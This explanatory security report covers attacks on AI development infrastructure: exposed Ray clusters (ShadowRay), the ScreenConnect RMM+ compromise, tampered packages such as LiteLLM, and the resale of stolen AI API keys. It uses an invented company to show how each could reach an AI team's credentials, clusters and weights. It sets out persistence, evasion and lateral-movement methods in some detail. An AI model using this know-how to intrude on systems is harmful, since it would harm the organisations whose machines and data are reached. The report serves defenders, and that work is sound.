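# Attacks on AI development and deployment through remote-access and orchestration software

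## The software that can run commands across an AI team's machines

Remote-access and orchestration software lets people run programs on remote machines. Remote administration software lets a technician see a distant laptop's screen or run commands on it. Versions that handle many machines at once are sold as remote monitoring and management (RMM) tools. Orchestration software decides which programs run on which machines in a cluster and starts them. Teams that develop artificial intelligence depend on both, and on several other programs with similar powers, because training and serving a model takes more machines than anyone could manage by hand. An attacker who gains use of such a program can reach the machines it controls, often without having to write malware for them.

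The extent of that reach is easiest to see in a single team. Larkmoor is an invented company with a typical setup. Its forty employees adapt an openly available language model to read insurance claims and sell the result as an online service.

### From laptop to served model

Work at Larkmoor starts on an engineer's laptop, in Microsoft's code editor Visual Studio Code. The engineer has installed a dozen extensions (small programs from the editor's marketplace), including an AI coding assistant. An extension can do whatever the editor can, which includes reading and writing files, making network requests and starting other programs, according to Visual Studio Code's *Extension runtime security*. Since version 1.97, the editor has asked users to confirm that they trust a publisher when they first install one of its extensions, but that confirmation also covers the publishers of any other extensions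 it depends on. When the engineer opens a folder on a remote machine or in a container, extensions can also run there, in the remote host that Visual Studio Code's *Extension Host* describes.

The laptop also holds the engineer's credentials, most of which are access tokens. An access token is a string that a program presents to prove it may act, and it works for anyone who has a copy until it expires or someone revokes it. Larkmoor's engineer has one for GitHub, which stores the company's source code, and a thief who copied it could download that code without a password. Browsers keep similar strings so that users don't have to log in again on every page. *Inside the underground market for AI access*, by Okta, a company that sells login systems, describes how thieves replay a stolen string to skip the login screen.

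The engineer's code depends on several hundred packages, which are bundles of other people's code from the public registries PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). The packages, not the registries, run code on Larkmoor's laptops, build machines and training cluster, with the rights of whoever installs them. Larkmoor also publishes a small package of its own, which customers use to connect to the service. A thief with the token for releasing new versions of that package could put code on the customers' machines.

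When the engineer submits a change, a build pipeline runs the automated steps that turn source code into a released package or a running service. Larkmoor uses GitHub Actions, which runs the jobs listed in a workflow file on machines called runners. A job may run any command in that file, including ready-made steps ("actions") by outside authors. The pipeline's secrets include the package-publishing token and a token that GitHub issues to each job for the repository. GitHub warns in its security guidance that one compromised action would have access to every secret configured for the repository and might be able to write to the repository.

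GitHub recommends least privilege, which means giving each person, program or token only the permissions its task needs. At Larkmoor, the job that runs the tests can read the source code but cannot change it. GitHub also recommends that jobs log in to cloud services with short-lived identity tokens (OIDC tokens) instead of stored, long-lived passwords. The build platform issues each running job a token that proves which project and workflow the job belongs to. Larkmoor uses these tokens to deploy to its cloud provider.

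Most of Larkmoor's jobs run on GitHub's own runners, each a clean virtual machine that is deleted after the job. Tests that need a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip used to train models, run on a machine in Larkmoor's office. GitHub warns that untrusted code can permanently compromise a self-hosted runner like this one. Any change that preserves an attacker's access after a restart, or after the original malicious program is gone, is called persistence. On Larkmoor's office machine, it might be a scheduled task that fetches new instructions every night.

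Training runs on a cluster of rented GPU machines managed by Ray, which is open-source orchestration software. An engineer submits a job, and Ray distributes it across the cluster. According to the project's documentation, *Security*, Ray "faithfully executes code that is passed to it", whether that code is a tuning experiment or a rootkit (malware that hides deep in a system). Anyone who can reach the network ports of Ray's dashboard or job service can run code on the cluster. Ray does not isolate jobs on the same cluster from each other or control what each developer may do.

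Ray has let operators require an access token since version 2.52.0. Ray's *Token Authentication* states that the setting is off by default and that turning it on produces a single fixed token for the whole cluster. This makes it hard to give each user only the access they need. At Larkmoor, for example, the intern's laptop and the head of training's laptop hold the same token. The cluster's machines also carry a cloud credential that lets any job read the storage holding the training data and the finished weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

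Larkmoor's product sends the hardest claims to commercial models from three outside providers. Those requests pass through a model gateway, a program that forwards an application's requests to AI providers and often holds the API keys for all of them. Larkmoor uses the open-source gateway LiteLLM, which runs on one small server. That server should run nothing else, but the team installs LiteLLM from PyPI like any other package, so anyone who alters the package can control what code the server runs.

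Everything else goes to Larkmoor's own model, which runs on production servers managed by Kubernetes. Kubernetes is orchestration software that starts containers (programs packaged with everything they need to run) and restarts them when they fail. The build pipeline sets which version Kubernetes starts. The servers hold a copy of the weights, a database password and the customers' claims, and anyone with an administrator's Kubernetes credential can start any container on any of them.

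The remaining program is a remote-support tool, unrelated to AI, that Larkmoor's two IT staff use to look after the laptops. A client on every laptop runs with administrator rights and keeps a connection open to the vendor's console. From the console, the staff can view a screen, copy files or run one command on all forty machines. Intruders normally have to build their own control channel, the path by which an attacker sends commands to a compromised machine and receives the results. An attacker who took over Larkmoor's console could send commands over the connection that the IT staff use every day.

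### Four ways to subvert a tool

A subverted tool is legitimate software that carries out an attacker's commands, whether or not anyone has altered its code. A tool can be subverted in four ways, which differ more than the shared name suggests.

In the simplest case, an outsider uses an interface that requires no credentials. Larkmoor's Ray dashboard would be such an interface if someone exposed its port to the internet and left the token setting at its default. The software would still be working as documented.

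When attackers use stolen access, they pass the interface's access check with a copied token, a password or an administrator's open console session. Mitchell's *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (2026) describes an example from the September edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a recurring report by the Google team that follows hacking groups. An intruder entered a company's cloud environment through an exposed GitHub access token, switched on its AI services, started new machines and requested a larger GPU quota. A cloud platform cannot easily distinguish such requests from a legitimate increase in research activity.

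An attacker can also install a genuine copy of a tool. Suppose a caller who claims to be from IT talks Larkmoor's accountant into installing a well-known remote-support client, which connects to an account the caller opened. The vendor's signature on the file is valid, and Larkmoor's own console shows nothing unusual because the new client does not report to it.

Finally, attackers can put their own code in a tool before the victim installs it. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP did this to LiteLLM, the gateway in Larkmoor's chain. Attackers also distribute altered tools through fake downloads. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, relays a Ukrainian warning that hackers linked to the Russian group Sandworm have posed as recruiters and IT firms since at least May 2026 to get system administrators to download trojanised software, meaning software with a malicious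 part hidden in it. To the victim this feels much like the accountant's phone call, because a stranger is again urging them to install something. But a trojanised file differs from the one the original developer released, and comparing the two can expose it.

These categories describe steps of an intrusion, so one intrusion can involve several. In May 2026 GitHub confirmed that an outsider had reached about 3,800 of its internal repositories, probably through a "poisoned" Visual Studio Code extension on an employee's device (Infosecurity Magazine, *GitHub Confirms Breach of Internal Repositories*). The extension was an altered tool. According to Jacobs (2026), in *Hackers breach GitHub and access 3,800 internal repositories now listed for sale*, the attackers then used credentials from that machine to copy the repositories, which is stolen access. The category can also depend on whose machine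 is being considered. Jacobs describes TeamPCP using stolen credentials to publish tampered updates, sometimes under a real maintainer's name, which is stolen access for the maintainer and an altered tool for everyone who installs the update.

A genuine console with a faulty plug-in is harder to classify. Suppose Larkmoor's support console asks everyone for a password and a code from their phone, and the IT staff have connected it to their ticketing system with a plug-in. Because of a flaw in the plug-in, requests addressed to it reach the console without passing the login page. An outsider discovers this and runs commands on all forty laptops. This is an open interface, because the attacker did not have to log in. New passwords and phone codes would not help, since the attack bypasses the login page, and a signature check would pass, since both the console and the plug-in are unaltered.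 Larkmoor would have to repair or remove the plug-in, or put the console on a network that outsiders cannot reach.

The case would become one of stolen access if the plug-in gave the outsider a valid administrator's session, because the outsider would then hold a credential. That session would keep working after the plug-in was repaired, until someone revoked it. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a related real flaw. Before Google alerted the vendor, criminals had prepared a way to skip the second login step on a popular web-based administration tool, almost certainly with an AI model's help, and planned to use it on a mass scale. The method worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password, so it still depended on stolen access. Changing the stolen password would shut the attacker out, but requiring the second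 login step would not.

The choice of defence depends on what the attacker had to present, install or change, since a defence can only work at that point. Logins and network barriers close an open interface. Short-lived tokens and least privilege limit how much a thief can do with stolen access, and for how long. A list of programs that staff may install is the natural control against the accountant's genuine support client, because the file itself has nothing wrong with it. Code signing and build provenance (a signed record of how a package came to be) help mainly against altered tools, and they do not catch all of those. Infosecurity Magazine reports that TeamPCP's malware took tokens from the memory of GitHub's build runners, which the group could use to publish compromised packages that passed automated trust checks.

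### What attackers want from an AI team

Coverage of these attacks uses several names for TeamPCP. Google's reports call it UNC6780, and the May report from Google Threat Intelligence Group lists the two names as aliases. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) adds a third, Altered Spider. Google attributes the six-hour campaign in that headline to a financially motivated attacker it does not name, and nothing ties the campaign to TeamPCP. Socket, a company that sells protection against tampered packages, counted about 20 waves of TeamPCP attacks and more than 500 altered tools and packages by May 2026, according to figures Jacobs cites.

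The group seeks credentials, which it sells or passes to ransomware and extortion gangs. Stolen keys for AI services have become valuable. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) quotes Google's analysts, who count the cost of premium models and computing power among the main obstacles for criminals who want to use AI. Theft removes that cost. Mitchell reports from the same September study that average underground prices for accounts with Gemini, Claude and AI coding tools more than doubled during the year. Some password-stealing programs now look for the settings files of coding assistants, which may contain keys in plain text. Google also found a server on which attackers were sorting and checking more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including AI keys.

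Much of this access goes to resellers. Unit 42, the research and incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has described how these resellers, known as transfer stations, operate. They gather keys from stolen accounts, exposed file shares, public code and, more recently, self-spreading npm packages, and load them into a proxy server, usually one of a few open-source programs. Customers buy credits anonymously, often on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao, and send their prompts to the proxy, which forwards each one under someone else's key and rotates among the keys. The proxy is structurally a model gateway, the same kind of program that Larkmoor runs for itself.

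The AI provider bills the key's owner. Providers charge by the token (a small chunk of text, not an access token), and many set no limit on use, so the owner may learn of the theft from the invoice. A thief with a privileged developer account can also create new keys, lift the billing limit and turn off usage alerts. Some resellers don't depend on theft. Google's May report also describes groups that pool accounts, exploit free trials and use scripts to register new accounts.

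The sums are large for a company of Larkmoor's size. In cases Unit 42 worked on, resellers used exposed credentials within minutes and ran up nearly a million dollars in charges before anyone stopped them. (Business Standard's account of the report says "millions".) By November 2026 Google's incident responders had seen charges above $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Underground shops that Google calls "LLM Mixers" were selling access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* lists three losses: nearly $1 million, $600,000, and a $25,000 bill for a lone software architect. Some of these may be the same incidents, and all three companies sell products to address the problem. Unit 42's page, for example, recommends Palo Alto's own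 AI gateway. The figures are good evidence that a single key can cost its owner a large sum, but we can infer little from them about how often this happens.

Some intruders want to use the victim's machines. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the intruder with the exposed GitHub token was running GPUs at the victim's expense in April 2026. Google also suspects UNC6508, a group it links to China, of running openly available models inside other organisations' clouds. This saves money and keeps the group's prompts away from commercial providers, who watch for misuse. Using a victim's machines also helps hide the attacker. In the six-hour campaign, the attacker worked from the victim's cloud, so the traffic came from a legitimate company's addresses.

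Attackers also try to sell stolen source code. TeamPCP wanted a single buyer to pay at least $50,000 for GitHub's internal repositories, a lower price than might be expected, and threatened to publish the code if it found no buyer. It insisted that this was "not a ransom". Google's September report covers several extortion cases in which other attackers took models, prompts and source code from technology, healthcare and media companies. In one case, they stole drug research and a proprietary model from a healthcare company and threatened to publish both.

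A stolen model is most useful to the thief if it includes the weights. Larkmoor keeps the weights on its production servers, which it guards most closely, and in cloud storage that every job on the Ray cluster can read.

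## Remote-support tools turned against the machines they manage

Larkmoor's IT staff use a support tool with a design common to most such products. A client program on each laptop, the agent, connects outward to a relay, a server that passes traffic between the laptop and the technicians. The console, usually a web page, lists the connected machines. When a technician picks one, the relay joins the technician's client program to that machine's agent, and the technician sees its screen. Because the agent connects from inside the network, nobody has to open a port in the home router or company firewall.

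ScreenConnect, a widely used product from ConnectWise, has a function called Run Command that lets a technician send one command to a selected group of machines. The agent on each machine can run it as SYSTEM, the most powerful built-in Windows account.

Many of ScreenConnect's customers are managed service providers (MSPs), firms that look after other companies' computers. A single MSP console may reach the machines of dozens of unrelated businesses. Customers can let ConnectWise host the relay and console in its cloud or run both on their own servers (on-premises).

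### Altered copies, from SolarWinds to WireGuard

In the best-known attacks on administrators' tools, intruders changed the software itself. Many companies and government agencies used SolarWinds' Orion product to monitor their networks. In 2020 SolarWinds sent its customers Orion updates that contained a back door. Intruders had added the code in the company's build pipeline before SolarWinds signed the release, so the signature was valid. Up to 18,000 customers installed a compromised update. The intruders, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, pursued only a small share of these customers, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

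In 2022 Microsoft reported that North Korean hackers had posed as recruiters on LinkedIn and sent engineers and IT support staff doctored copies of PuTTY, a popular program for logging in to remote machines, and of several similar tools. This was easier than breaking into the systems of the tools' developers, because the hackers only had to persuade a job applicant to run a file. The Sandworm-linked campaign in CERT-EU's 2026 bulletin follows the same pattern, and its bait includes a trojanised client for WireGuard, which creates encrypted private connections between machines. System administrators are valuable targets because their computers hold the logins for everyone else's.

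All of these attackers had to write malicious code and hide it inside a working program, a step many intruders in 2026 have skipped.

### Genuine agents that report to an attacker

Whoever configures a remote-support agent controls it. The installer contains either a relay address or an enrolment key that assigns the machine to an account, and an attacker only has to supply their own. *Fake Adobe and Zoom Updates Install ScreenConnect for Persistent Remote Access* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a campaign in which fake updates installed ScreenConnect agents. The security company Securonix read the relay settings in the installers and found that they pointed to three groups of attacker-controlled servers. *Operation BlueDash Deploys Level RMM and ScreenConnect via Fake Teams Update* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes another campaign, in which a fake Microsoft Store page led to the official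 installer for Level, another RMM product. The attackers' script then enrolled the machine with their own key.

A malicious copy of a remote-support tool can behave identically to an approved one because both can be the same file from the same vendor, with the same features and the same kind of connection to a relay. If the attacker has an account in the vendor's cloud, even the server's address may match. Antivirus software that judges a file by its contents can't distinguish the two copies. TrendAI's *Living Off Trusted Software* reports several intrusions in which attackers used code-signed ScreenConnect clients that they had only reconfigured.

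The signature can even help the attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake SSA Emails Drive Venomous#Helper Phishing Campaign* reports Securonix's findings on an operation that compromised more than 80 organisations, most of them in the United States. Victims who thought they were downloading a Social Security statement received a installer for SimpleHelp, a remote-support tool, that carried its maker's valid signature. Windows therefore showed them a blue prompt naming a verified publisher instead of the red warning that unsigned malware typically triggers. After opening the file, victims only had to approve that prompt. The attackers used a cracked copy from 2017, so they paid for no licence and the vendor had no customer record of them.

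Attackers often install more than one tool so that they keep access if a defender finds and removes the first. The Venomous#Helper operators paired SimpleHelp with ScreenConnect, and the BlueDash script fetched ScreenConnect alongside Level. *How RMM abuse gives attackers a way in that looks like business* (Markovic, 2026) describes a case from Huntress, which sells security monitoring, largely to smaller businesses and MSPs. A fake service agreement installed Tiflux, which the intruder used to add UltraVNC, Splashtop and ScreenConnect to the same computer. Microsoft's *Signed malware impersonating workplace apps deploys RMM backdoors* (March 2026) describes counterfeit Teams, Zoom and Adobe Reader programs that installed ScreenConnect, Tactical RMM and Mesh Agent. Microsoft's *Phishing Abuses RMM Tools for Persistent Access* (September 2026) also covers the use of multiple tools.

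Jamie Levy of Huntress says attackers have no reason to build a tool "you can just pull off the shelf". If anything gives them away, it is how they use the tool. After enrolling a machine, the BlueDash operators checked its disk protection and firewall and listed its local administrators. ZeroBEC, the email security company that investigated, says defenders can look for such commands from tools the IT department never approved. Securonix watched one machine infected by Venomous#Helper for an hour and counted 986 new processes, although no operator was active. One background task checked the mouse position every 23 seconds, perhaps so the attackers could wait until the user left the desk.

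### The ScreenConnect attacks of November 2026

On 11 November 2026 an attacker began sending commands through other people's consoles. Huntress saw the intruder use Run Command to install rogue ScreenConnect clients on at least 288 machines in 48 organisations. The intruder compromised about a third of the machines in the first ten minutes and all of them within about 90. These figures cover only Huntress's own customers, so the full number was probably higher. Splashtop, which repeats the figures in *SCKit ScreenConnect attacks*, competes with ScreenConnect's maker, ConnectWise, and ends the article with a sales pitch, but IT Masters Mag's *Ataque a ScreenConnect compromete casi 300 equipos* gives the same numbers from Huntress.

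The attacker got in through a flaw very like the one in the plug-in at Larkmoor. RMM+ is an extension by an independent developer that lets other programs manage ScreenConnect sessions without a technician at the console. A single access key protects its interface, which can run remote commands. Huntress found that in versions 1.0.31 and 1.0.32 the key was blank by default and the check accepted a blank key, so a request without a key passed if the administrator had never set one.

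Multi-factor login, which requires a phone code or similar proof in addition to a password, could not help because, as in the Larkmoor example, nobody logged in. RMM+ checked only its shared key and bypassed ScreenConnect's user accounts, roles and login codes. In the records Huntress examined, commands reached machines without a matching login, and the logs linked those commands to RMM+.

A 2026 flaw in SimpleHelp, CVE-2026-48558, affected servers that let technicians sign in through an outside identity service. According to Help Net Security's *SimpleHelp RMM flaw could give attackers full access to managed endpoints (CVE-2026-48558)*, an attacker could create a new technician account and bypass multi-factor login the first time they used it, even on a server that enforced multi-factor login. An administrator could find and delete the new account.

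Most of the RMM+ installations Huntress found were legitimate. Someone had apparently added the extension for a project and left it in place. A ScreenConnect administrator can run code on the server by uploading an extension, which Huntress' *A Catastrophe For Control* calls a feature. That report analyzes a 2024 flaw that let outsiders create their own administrator account.

ConnectWise's *Latest Advisories* (2026) reports that the company found at least one of five extensions from the RMM+ family in about 400 partner environments and disabled the extensions wherever it could. ConnectWise stressed that an installed extension did not prove a compromise. It also said that it cannot see what happens inside partners' environments after an intruder gets in, so it could not count the victims.

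Early on 12 November, ConnectWise reported no evidence of "a vulnerability in ScreenConnect itself". Sixteen hours later, it said only that it had no evidence that the attackers had used a ScreenConnect vulnerability to gain initial access. The later statement fits the facts better, since the attackers' toolkit contained code for exploiting a ScreenConnect flaw after they had gained access. Keeping ScreenConnect up to date would not have stopped them from getting in through RMM+. Cybernews' *IT firms and their clients hit* quotes Huntress as listing the most current versions among those affected.

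Once inside, the attackers used a toolkit of 16 files, which Huntress named SCKit, to stop the legitimate ScreenConnect client and replace it with a rogue copy. The copy reused the original's code libraries so that the machine still looked normal. The toolkit also set Microsoft's built-in antivirus program to ignore certain locations. On one machine the rogue client ran as a service called "Windows Update Agent". Sophos, another security company, saw similar silent installations and traced them to at least three ScreenConnect environments that attackers had probably hijacked.

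This substitution let the attackers keep their access without relying on RMM+. An MSP that disabled the extension the next morning would have blocked that way in, but the rogue clients would have kept connecting to the attackers' relay. Huntress saw some machines become infected again soon after their owners reconnected them to the network, because isolating a machine does not remove what is already on it.

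A second wave on 13 November hit 205 machines in 41 organisations, according to Splashtop's account of Huntress's data. The same day, ConnectWise relayed reports of further attacks on on-premises servers where the extensions were still active. It could disable the extensions in its own cloud but not on partners' servers. ConnectWise declared its investigation complete on 16 November, while attacks on those servers continued. Neither company publicly attributed the first wave to a known group.

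### From the managed machine to the technician

Support software normally gives the technician control over the managed machine, but a separate flaw, CVE-2026-84869, reversed this. ConnectWise's *ScreenConnect™ 26.6.5 Security Patch* (2026) describes a missing permission check in the client program that could allow someone to send a file across during an active session and run it without the technician's confirmation. ConnectWise rated the flaw's severity 9.9 out of 10 and fixed it on 8 September, two months before the RMM+ attacks.

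A technician's computer is a more valuable target than any machine it manages, because its open console session may reach every customer. The SCKit toolkit was designed to attack that computer when a technician connected to an infected machine. It would wait about 2.5 seconds, then send a file to the technician's computer and run it. It would steal the session cookie, the string that keeps a browser logged in, and use it in the console to reach other customers' machines.

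Huntress has not seen this method of spreading succeed. Cybernews calls SCKit a worm and says Huntress detected it on 288 machines, but the attackers put it on those machines with Run Command. ConnectWise tested client version 26.6.5 and confirmed that it blocks the technique.

Huntress had encountered the same technique in August. *Rogue ScreenConnect Installations Across Unrelated Hosts Suggest Worm-Like Activity* (2026) describes three incidents at separate organisations that each began with a deceived user. One victim was searching for a refund form from Geek Squad, an American computer-repair service, and another had let a supposed helper connect through Windows' built-in Quick Assist tool. In all three incidents, a rogue ScreenConnect client ran four scripts. The first checked the computer's memory and looked for security products and existing copies of ScreenConnect. The later ones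 used the results to choose what to install, which on some machines included a cryptocurrency miner.

Some of the packages contained ScreenConnect clients whose code the attackers had altered, and there were nine versions of these clients. When a technician connected, an altered client put the four scripts in an ordinary file-transfer message, marked them to run on arrival and queued them for the technician's computer. It recorded the session to avoid sending the scripts twice, then deleted the record when the technician disconnected, so it would send them again at the next connection.

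It was unclear at first whether this campaign relied on CVE-2026-84869. ConnectWise acknowledged a file-transfer problem on 3 September and told partners to turn off file transfers until it had a fix. By 7 September it had not confirmed a technical link, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers use rogue ScreenConnect clients to spread malware* (2026). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *ConnectWise security advisory (AV26-903)* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities by 11 September.

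Attackers kept trying this method through the autumn. Network Security Magazine's *Hackers Exploit Critical ScreenConnect Flaw to Hijack MSP Technician PCs Without Warning* reports that Huntress also counted at least 688,000 requests to run a file, sent from 29 internet addresses to 42 ScreenConnect servers between 20 October and 16 November. These requests were automated and may have compromised only a tiny number of computers by comparison. When the method worked, the technician saw no prompt, and a rogue client was running about nine seconds later. In a more deliberate case in October, an attacker joined three real support sessions as a guest and tried to plant a script that would run whenever the technician's computer started.

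The September fix protects only technicians who have installed it. Updating the server or using the cloud version does not automatically update the program on a technician's computer, so in November ConnectWise asked all partners to check each workstation. It also told them not to examine a suspect machine through ScreenConnect, because opening a session to that machine triggers the transfer.

### How common the abuse is, and whom it affects

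Attackers used legitimate RMM software in 45% of the incidents that Huntress recorded on endpoints (computers and servers on a network) in the first quarter of 2026, Markovic reports. The figure covers only incidents that Huntress detected among its own customers, so it is not the share of companies attacked this way. It may also be higher than elsewhere, because Huntress looks hard for rogue support tools and sells a service that finds them. Its customers also rely on remote-support tools more than most, since so many of them use an MSP.

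Huntress' two figures are not directly comparable. *Rogue RMMs* reports that RMM abuse made up 17.3% of attackers' remote-access methods in 2024. The newer figure is a share of incidents, so comparing the two does not establish that the problem almost tripled. Huntress also reports a 277% rise in RMM abuse during 2025, which is better evidence of growth, but again only among the customers it monitors.

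Most known victims of these campaigns were general businesses, often customers of a managed service provider (MSP). Huntress, Sophos, ConnectWise and Microsoft name no AI company among them, and no confirmed attack on an AI developer through its remote-support tool had become public by early December 2026. However, security companies seldom name victims, so this is weak evidence that AI companies were not among them.

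Two details link these campaigns to AI, but only weakly. One script in the August campaign was named PyTorchFix, after a software library for building AI models, but nothing in Huntress's account suggests that the attackers were targeting PyTorch users. Markovic also describes a campaign that used a fake download of Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chatbot application, and reached 29 organisations in two days. The fake application delivered SectopRAT, malware written for spying on and controlling a computer, rather than a legitimate support tool. The bait would have appealed to anyone who wanted to use an AI assistant, in any kind of business.

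The reason for concern at a company like Larkmoor is therefore its set-up. The RMM+ attack required a ScreenConnect console with a forgotten extension, and it would have worked whether the laptops managed through that console held insurance claims or tokens for a model's source code. Larkmoor's own staff could list the extensions on their console, but a start-up that leaves its IT to an MSP would have to ask the MSP which ones are installed.

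## Cluster schedulers that accept jobs from strangers

RMM+ let intruders in because it accepted a blank key. Ray, which runs Larkmoor's training cluster, could not require a key until November 2025. Its developers relied on the surrounding network to block outsiders, but many operators exposed their clusters to the internet.

### What happens to a submitted job

A Ray cluster has one head node and any number of worker nodes. The head node tracks the machines and how many processors and GPUs each has free, and the workers do most of the computing. Suppose an engineer at Larkmoor wants to find which of twenty training settings produces the best model. The engineer writes one Python program, and Ray splits it into tasks and places each task on a machine with enough free capacity. If a worker fails, Ray can rerun its tasks on other machines.

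The engineer can reach the cluster through the dashboard, a web page that shows the machines, the jobs and their logs. Ray also hosts a job interface alongside the dashboard, which takes requests from other programs. Ray Client lets someone work interactively from a laptop. A job is essentially a command, which Ray starts much as an operating system starts any program.

A filter based on what a job does would have to block legitimate training jobs to stop an intruder's, since both may install packages, read cloud storage, start other programs and open network connections. Ray could have checked who sent each job, but for years it did not. Other parts of Ray besides the dashboard are also sensitive. According to Ray's security page, the cluster's machines exchange Python objects in a format called pickle, which can run code when the receiver unpacks it.

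### The first ShadowRay attacks

Ray's job interface accepts work without a login, so an attacker can send the same kind of request that an engineer would. The CVE catalogue, a public list of software flaws, records this as CVE-2023-48022.

Oligo Security, which sells software that monitors programs as they run, reported in March 2024 that attackers were exploiting cluster schedulers that accept jobs from strangers. It named the campaign ShadowRay. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) dates the earliest observed attacks in that campaign to late 2023. The intruders stole secrets, copied data from running AI workloads and installed programs that used the machines' computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo calls ShadowRay the first known campaign against AI workloads.

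The size of that first campaign is hard to determine. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that attackers had compromised thousands of exposed servers, but also that only a few thousand were exposed at the time. Both statements can be true only if the attackers had reached a large share of the exposed clusters.

Anyscale, which develops Ray, responded with configuration advice and offers a tool that checks a cluster for open ports. The developers fixed some related problems but left the open job interface unchanged.

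### The campaign of November 2025

In early November 2025, Oligo found a different group, working under the name IronErn440, inside Ray clusters. The operation may have begun as early as September 2024. Much of Oligo's evidence comes from job histories and logs on compromised dashboards, and from the attackers' code repository, which showed each change to their scripts. Oligo does not name the victims, so readers cannot check its findings against a cluster owner's account.

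To find clusters that would accept its jobs, the group first sent a tiny test job to addresses across the internet. The job made any machine that ran it contact a free callback service, which security testers use for the same purpose. A working firewall blocked the job, so each callback identified an open cluster to the attackers. Later, the group ran the search from compromised clusters, so the test jobs reached new victims from the addresses of earlier ones.

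Oligo calls the result a self-propagating botnet, meaning a network of hijacked machines that spreads to new machines on its own. In its step-by-step description, however, the hijacked clusters found new targets, but the attackers then sent each one the full program. Oligo suspects the attackers may have automated that step too, because they recovered so quickly when they lost an account.

The full job began by examining the machine. Some versions continued only if it had at least four processors, a minimum the group later raised to eight. When a job failed, Ray recorded the error in the job's log, where the attackers could read it. They then corrected their code and submitted it again. Oligo believes that an AI model wrote much of this code. That is plausible, but it is a judgment based on style, since the evidence is the code's tutorial-style comments and pointless status messages.

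The attackers used Ray's own scheduling to spread within a cluster. Their program requested a list of working machines from Ray and submitted a task pinned to each one, using an option that engineers use when a task has to run on a particular machine. An intruder on an ordinary network usually needs another password or flaw to get from one machine to the next, but these attackers needed no further break-in, however many machines the cluster had.

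The miner then took about 60% of the cluster's capacity. Oligo describes this as a limit on processor use, yet its screenshots show processors running at 99% or 100%. Both can be true if the limit applied to the number of processors the miner occupied. On one large cluster, 60% of the machines were running at full load, which left room for the owner's jobs and gave the engineers less reason to investigate. The attackers also named the miner after ordinary system components. On machines with GPUs, the dashboard showed 0% GPU use while the miner held 23.9 GB of GPU memory, because the miner ran outside the work that Ray was measuring.

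To keep their access, the attackers set up a scheduled task that fetched a script from GitLab, a code-hosting site, every 15 minutes and ran it. They could change what every hijacked machine did by editing that one file. They also added their own login key to some machines and opened reverse tunnels, which are connections from inside a network to an outside server that let an outsider reach back in. One tunnel stayed open for 22 hours. Deleting the malicious job from Ray would have left all of this in place, and so would closing the dashboard to the internet, since the machines were now connecting outward.

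GitLab removed the group's repository on 5 November, after Oligo reported it. Five days later the group was using GitHub. When GitHub blocked the group's account on 17 November, the group opened another within two hours.

The attackers' scripts looked for other groups' miners, stopped them and blocked the services those miners reported to. Some scripts also changed the machine's firewall to keep rivals from getting back in. An owner who finds a cluster's port closed therefore can't conclude that it was always closed, because an intruder may have closed it.

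### How much the attackers reached

Oligo's best-known figure is its count of exposed servers, which Lumelsky and Elbaz give as over 200,000 in one place and more than 230,000 in another, using data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Some of these servers were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Oligo does not estimate how many were honeypots or say how many of the real servers had been compromised. It describes the growth since 2024 as tenfold, although a rise from a few thousand to over 200,000 would be much steeper. In a June 2026 conference talk, Elbaz and Lumelsky (2026) repeated the figure of 230,000 and described the campaign as still active.

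One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines, and renting it at standard rates would have cost more than $3 million a year. Elsewhere, Oligo puts the value of such clusters at $4 million. The owner's loss was probably smaller than the yearly rental price, because the miner used only part of the cluster and for less than a year. Oligo does not report what the attackers earned.

Another server had access to a 240 GB archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. Oligo says the archive would expand to petabytes, which is hard to believe because the files, including models, would have to be compressed by a factor of several thousand. More importantly, Oligo shows that the attackers could have read the archive but does not report that they copied it. It has firmer evidence that they stole passwords. The settings of Ray jobs contained credentials that gave full control of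 a working application's database, and the attackers took them.

Larkmoor's cluster would have offered a similar prize, since a stranger's job could have used its cloud credential to read the finished weights.

### The dispute over whether it was a flaw

Ray's maintainers did not accept that CVE-2023-48022 described a flaw, because Ray is meant to run the code submitted to it. The documentation tells operators to run Ray only on a closed network and to enforce security outside the cluster, which keeps strangers from submitting jobs. On this view, an exposed cluster is a mistake by whoever exposed it, and a patch that stopped Ray from running arbitrary code would remove its main function.

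Critics such as Lumelsky and Elbaz reply that people expose Ray anyway, often without knowing it, and that calling the flaw disputed makes those clusters harder to find and fix. Vulnerability scanners typically compare a program's version with a list of affected and repaired versions. CVE-2023-48022 had no repaired version, so a scanner could detect Ray but could not identify a version to install. Many scanners would not have detected Ray at all, because it usually arrives as a Python package, often inside a container. Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026) warns that ordinary software inventories may miss it.

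Events since 2024 suggest that the maintainers were wrong to think written instructions were enough. Despite the warning and the port checker, a second, larger campaign succeeded against up-to-date versions of Ray. The number of exposed servers rose steeply, even if many were decoys. Ray also became more popular, so the share of users who ignored the advice may not have risen, but the number at risk did.

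The maintainers were right that a new version could not replace a closed network. A new version also helps only users who update, and many are slow to do so. In autumn 2026 pepy.tech's *ray*, a page of download statistics, attributed 4.4% of the quarter's downloads to version 2.53.0, which was then about ten months old. Nearly half went to versions grouped as "other". These figures count downloads, many of them by automated systems, and do not show which versions exposed clusters were running. A cluster that someone set up for a project and forgot is probably never updated.

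Still, checking who sent each job would have stopped both campaigns as Oligo describes them, without making Ray less useful. Anyscale came close to accepting this when it added such a check. Writing for the company in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, Saglam (2025) says that relying on the network had been enough in trusted environments but was "not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted deployments", which many AI teams run.

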